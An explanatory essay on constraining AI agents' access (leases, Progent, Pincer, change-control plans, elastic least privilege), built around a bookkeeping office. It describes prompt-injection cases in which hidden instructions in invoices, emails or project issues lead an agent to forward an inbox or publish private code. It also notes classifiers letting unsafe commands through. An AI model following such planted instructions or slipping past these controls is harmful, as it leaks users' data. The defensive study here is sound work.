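Leases suit version A well because it runs for a few minutes each night. A credential that expired after an hour would be useless to someone who stole it the next morning. The office could also give it a lease, valid from 1 to 3 January each year, that lets it create a ledger table.

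Something still has to issue a new credential every night. If a script on the same server does it, an attacker who controls the server can request one too. A script that renews the lease forever would also keep version A's mail permission active after the suppliers had moved to a web portal. The office could add a yearly lease that only the bookkeeper can renew, so that someone has to ask whether the job still exists.

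For version B, a lease gives little protection against an instruction hidden in an invoice, because the agent reads the invoice while its lease is running. Very short leases would limit the agent more, but they might end in the middle of a job. If a person has to approve each renewal, short leases also bring back the stream of prompts that people stop reading.

### Narrowing by default

An agent's access can also shrink automatically and grow only with approval. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reads the user's task and writes a list of allowed tool calls. The list can restrict details of a call, for example by allowing chat messages to only one person. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that are not on the list.

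As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current list $P$ allows and $P'$ is the proposed list, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) checks whether

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

If this holds, the new list takes effect at once. If the new list allows even one call that the old one did not, it needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular e-mail:

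1. The first list allows only a search for that e-mail.
2. The e-mail turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. This widens access, so somebody has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This narrows access and takes effect automatically.
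4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool for sending mail, the solver classes that as widening and the approver can refuse.

Progent reduced the success of hidden instructions in two sets of simulated tasks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking and travel, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The approver in both tests accepted every request, so the improvement came from the lists rather than the approver's judgement. That is reassuring for an office with a careless approver, but the main results do not test the approval step.

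Another comparison on AgentDojo comes close to testing a freeze. When the first list stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. Letting the list narrow, while approving every request to widen it, reduced the success rate of attacks to 1.0 percent and let the agent complete more tasks. Narrowing therefore seems to have helped more than unchecked widening hurt, although the difference is small. Refusing all widening lowered the attack rate slightly further.

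No attack succeeded with a human approver, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which most of the testers in Anthropic's study would not have met.

Only 6 percent of updates to the lists needed approval. The researchers had allowed non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, which probably kept the figure down. An office that restricts who can read its payroll folder should expect more requests. Even at 6 percent, an agent that updates its list ten times per task would request approval about six times every ten tasks.

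Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as an invoice with the wrong bank details. Automatic narrowing could also let an attacker who can influence the model remove access that the agent needs, stopping the job until somebody restores that access. A stopped job is usually better than a leaked inbox, but it could be expensive on the last day of a tax quarter.

Version A would gain nothing from this, since its two permissions suit every run. In Version B, the model could open an invoice and then limit the ledger tool to adding a single row for that supplier, which is much narrower than a standing permission to add rows.

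### A model that learns what its user allows

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human approver with a second model, called a digital twin. The twin learns from the user's earlier requests and decisions, then approves or denies the agent's requests for files. The operating system enforces these decisions, and the agent's access ends when each task does.

Pincer controls access to files instead of commands because a command's text may not show what it does. The paper cites a stress test in which Claude Code's classifier let through more than half of the unsafe operations. An agent could, for example, hide a command that deletes files in an innocently named test script. Under Pincer, the script could delete only files that the twin had already let the agent change.

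The twin becomes a target itself, since whoever manipulates it controls the agent's access. Pincer therefore makes three separate decisions about each file and grants access only if all three are favourable. One uses the user's own words and a record of the files that earlier tasks used, with file names scrambled to guard against misleading ones, such as a name that makes a file in a shared project look like the user's corrected tax return. For another, the twin also reads the file and the agent's reason for wanting it, so that it can apply rules about what a file contains. The third takes into account a list of likely needs that the twin draws up before the agent starts work.

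Rathee and colleagues invented two users, a software developer and a litigator, and gave each a work history. They tried 138 attacks and 161 legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage of requests each approver granted, counting only cases where the agent asked for the file in question.

| | Developer: forbidden files | Developer: needed files | Litigator: forbidden files | Litigator: needed files |
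|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 28.4 | 89.7 | 8.1 | 90.9 |
| Range of four other automatic approvers | 48.9 to 63.5 | 91.3 to 98.1 | 16.0 to 32.6 | 93.7 to 98.1 |

Pincer was the safest of the approvers, but it still gave the developer's agent more than a quarter of the forbidden files it asked for. It also refused about one in ten needed files. The researchers used a different model for each user, which may explain why the results were better for the litigator. The other approvers used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as an unprotected agent, and Pincer added a further two to three times.

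A learned approver can also drift. The twin's record includes every file that earlier tasks used, whether or not the user approved it, so one mistaken grant can become a precedent for the next. Ending access after each task stops permissions from piling up, and the twin is supposed to discard stale policies. But what it treats as normal access could still widen over the months, and the access matrix would not show the change.

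Version A does not need such an approver, because it opens the same folder every night. With version B, a request for the payroll folder would stand out against months of invoices. Payment reminders would be harder, since the twin would have to decide from one new sentence in the standing instruction whether the agent should see clients' addresses.

### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators face a similar problem with products that keep changing after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

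Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Both rules govern changes to a system, not to its permissions, but an office could treat access in the same way. When it approves version A, it could also agree that the program may later read ledger rows to catch duplicate invoices. The plan might first require version A to process fifty sample invoices correctly, including ten duplicates. An employee could then run the test and add the permission in an afternoon. An AWS permissions boundary could set the same upper limit, but it would not record why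 the office might want the permission or what test the program must pass first.

A plan helps only with changes that somebody foresaw. If nobody had thought of payment reminders, they would still need a full review. The office might respond by writing "any access the job requires" into the plan, which would approve everything in advance. A plan can also go out of date. If the office starts recording salaries in the ledger table, its old agreement to let version A read the rows should lapse.

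Tests are weaker evidence for version B, since an agent can pass fifty samples and still behave differently on the next invoice. Version B's plan should specify the model the office tested and expire when the model changes.

### Elastic least privilege

For agents that take on many different tasks, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which combines a ceiling, leases and a price on extra access. The design has open research questions, and nobody has yet tested it in practice. Their example is a coding assistant whose user owns a public project A, contributes to a public project D, and owns 48 private projects.

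| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, at no cost | Reading issues (reports and requests) in A and D |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy | Reading and changing code in all 50 projects, and proposing changes to others' projects |
| Ceiling | Operations and combinations that are always forbidden | Deletion, administrative changes, and the combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change things |
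| Cost | A charge per minute for access above the baseline | Depends on the permission and the situation |
| Budget | The units available to spend, which refill over time | At most 600, refilling at 5 a minute |
| Lease | The time limit on extra access | 60 minutes to read, 20 to write |

Charging for access is an older idea. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested that intelligence staff spend risk tokens to access secret documents. Later schemes relied on people wanting to save their budgets, partly because overspending could bring an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so software has to enforce its budget. But the software can also show an agent how many tokens every option would take, which would exhaust a person.

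The charge per minute is

$$\rho=s\sum_g h_g w_g,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

The sum covers each extra permission $g$ that the agent holds. The permission's power $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has recently made other requests. The multiplier $s$ depends on $\phi$, the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. If one of the three elements in the table is present, $s$ is 1.5, and if two are present, it is 3. With all three, the result would be infinite, so the software refuses the request.

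Suppose the user asks the agent, at minute 40, to fix a failing build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program) in project A. The session already contains untrusted text because strangers can write issues, so permission to read A's code counts for 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write would add a public channel, so holding both permissions would count for $3\times(1+3)=12$ units a minute.

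The agent reads the code for six minutes and finds the fault. At minute 46 it requests permission to write, and because this is its second request in a short time, the total charge comes to about 14 units a minute. It finishes at minute 52 and gives up both permissions. The cost is

$$6\times1.5+6\times14=93\text{ units}$$

An agent that took both permissions at the start and kept them for the full 20-minute lease would accrue $20\times12=240$ units and hold write access for 20 minutes instead of 6.

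Giving up access promptly saves more than waiting to request it. If the agent had taken both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, its total would have been 144 units. Returning them early saves 96 units, and reading first saves another 51. Nobody knows whether real agents would do either. When researchers labelled tools with a cost in the experiment described earlier, most models mainly put off using the powerful ones.

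In the second example, the agent is summarising issues in project D at minute 90 when it reads a hidden instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92 it requests access to one private project a minute. The session now contains untrusted text and private data, so $s$ is 3, and the repeated requests help raise the charge from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth project. At minute 96 the agent tries to propose a change to D, where anyone could read the code. The software blocks this because it would complete the forbidden combination.

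At minute 100, the agent does not have enough budget left for a ninth project. The software asks the owner about that project and adds later requests to the same message, which eventually covers 22 private projects. Shortly after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight projects. It tries to publish again at minute 125 and fails again, because the ceiling counts private data that the session has already read, even if the agent can no longer open the files.

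The ceiling stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read. A leak can take seconds, so a budget alone might not have stopped it in time. Sending the owner a single message also helps, because people review long runs of prompts poorly. A request for 22 private projects during a summary of public issues is hard to mistake for routine work.

Parkinson and colleagues describe both examples as illustrations from a short simulation, with numbers chosen to show how the mechanism works. The guarantees assume that the agent can act only through the software that issues its access. If a tool keeps its own password, or the agent finds one in an e-mail, the system can't charge for or block that access. Somebody must also label the tools correctly, because a tool wrongly marked as unable to send data could leak the code.

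Scope creep can return through the baseline. If an agent leases the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent, and it also suggests removing permissions the agent no longer uses. Parkinson and colleagues point out that frequent use shows that the agent needs access but does not show that permanent access is safe. They also warn that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate into over-entitlement". An owner who checks each suggestion separately could miss the accumulation, so someone should occasionally review the whole baseline as if the agent were new.

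Agents' actions can add up in the same way. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. A budget partly solves this problem by limiting how much extra access an agent can hold over time, but it does not measure the harm the agent does with that access.

At the bookkeeping office, the ceiling would stop version B from sending payment reminders in any session where it had read invoices. That would block the leak, but also a job the office wants done. The office could instead use two agents, one to enter invoices and another to send reminders. The second would see only client numbers, amounts and due dates, and no text that a supplier wrote. Ordinary code would have to check those fields before the second agent received them, because a new session gives no protection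 if the agent reads the same untrusted text.

### What governments advise

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is more cautious than any of these designs. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They call strict adherence to least privilege critical. They also warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged or share among several agents, which is another reason to use leases and give each agent its own account.

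The same agencies recommend widening an agent's access in phases, so they do not want it fixed permanently. But an agent that keeps to low-risk tasks will seldom have good reason to request much more access.

Taken literally, this advice rules out version B, because clients' invoices are confidential and a wrong ledger row can lead to a wrong payment. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive work, and version A is one. The office could keep version A for ordinary invoices and use a model only for the photographed ones that version A can't read. The model would receive one image at a time and return the supplier, client, amount and date for the bookkeeper to check. It wouldn't need access to the mailbox or the ledger.
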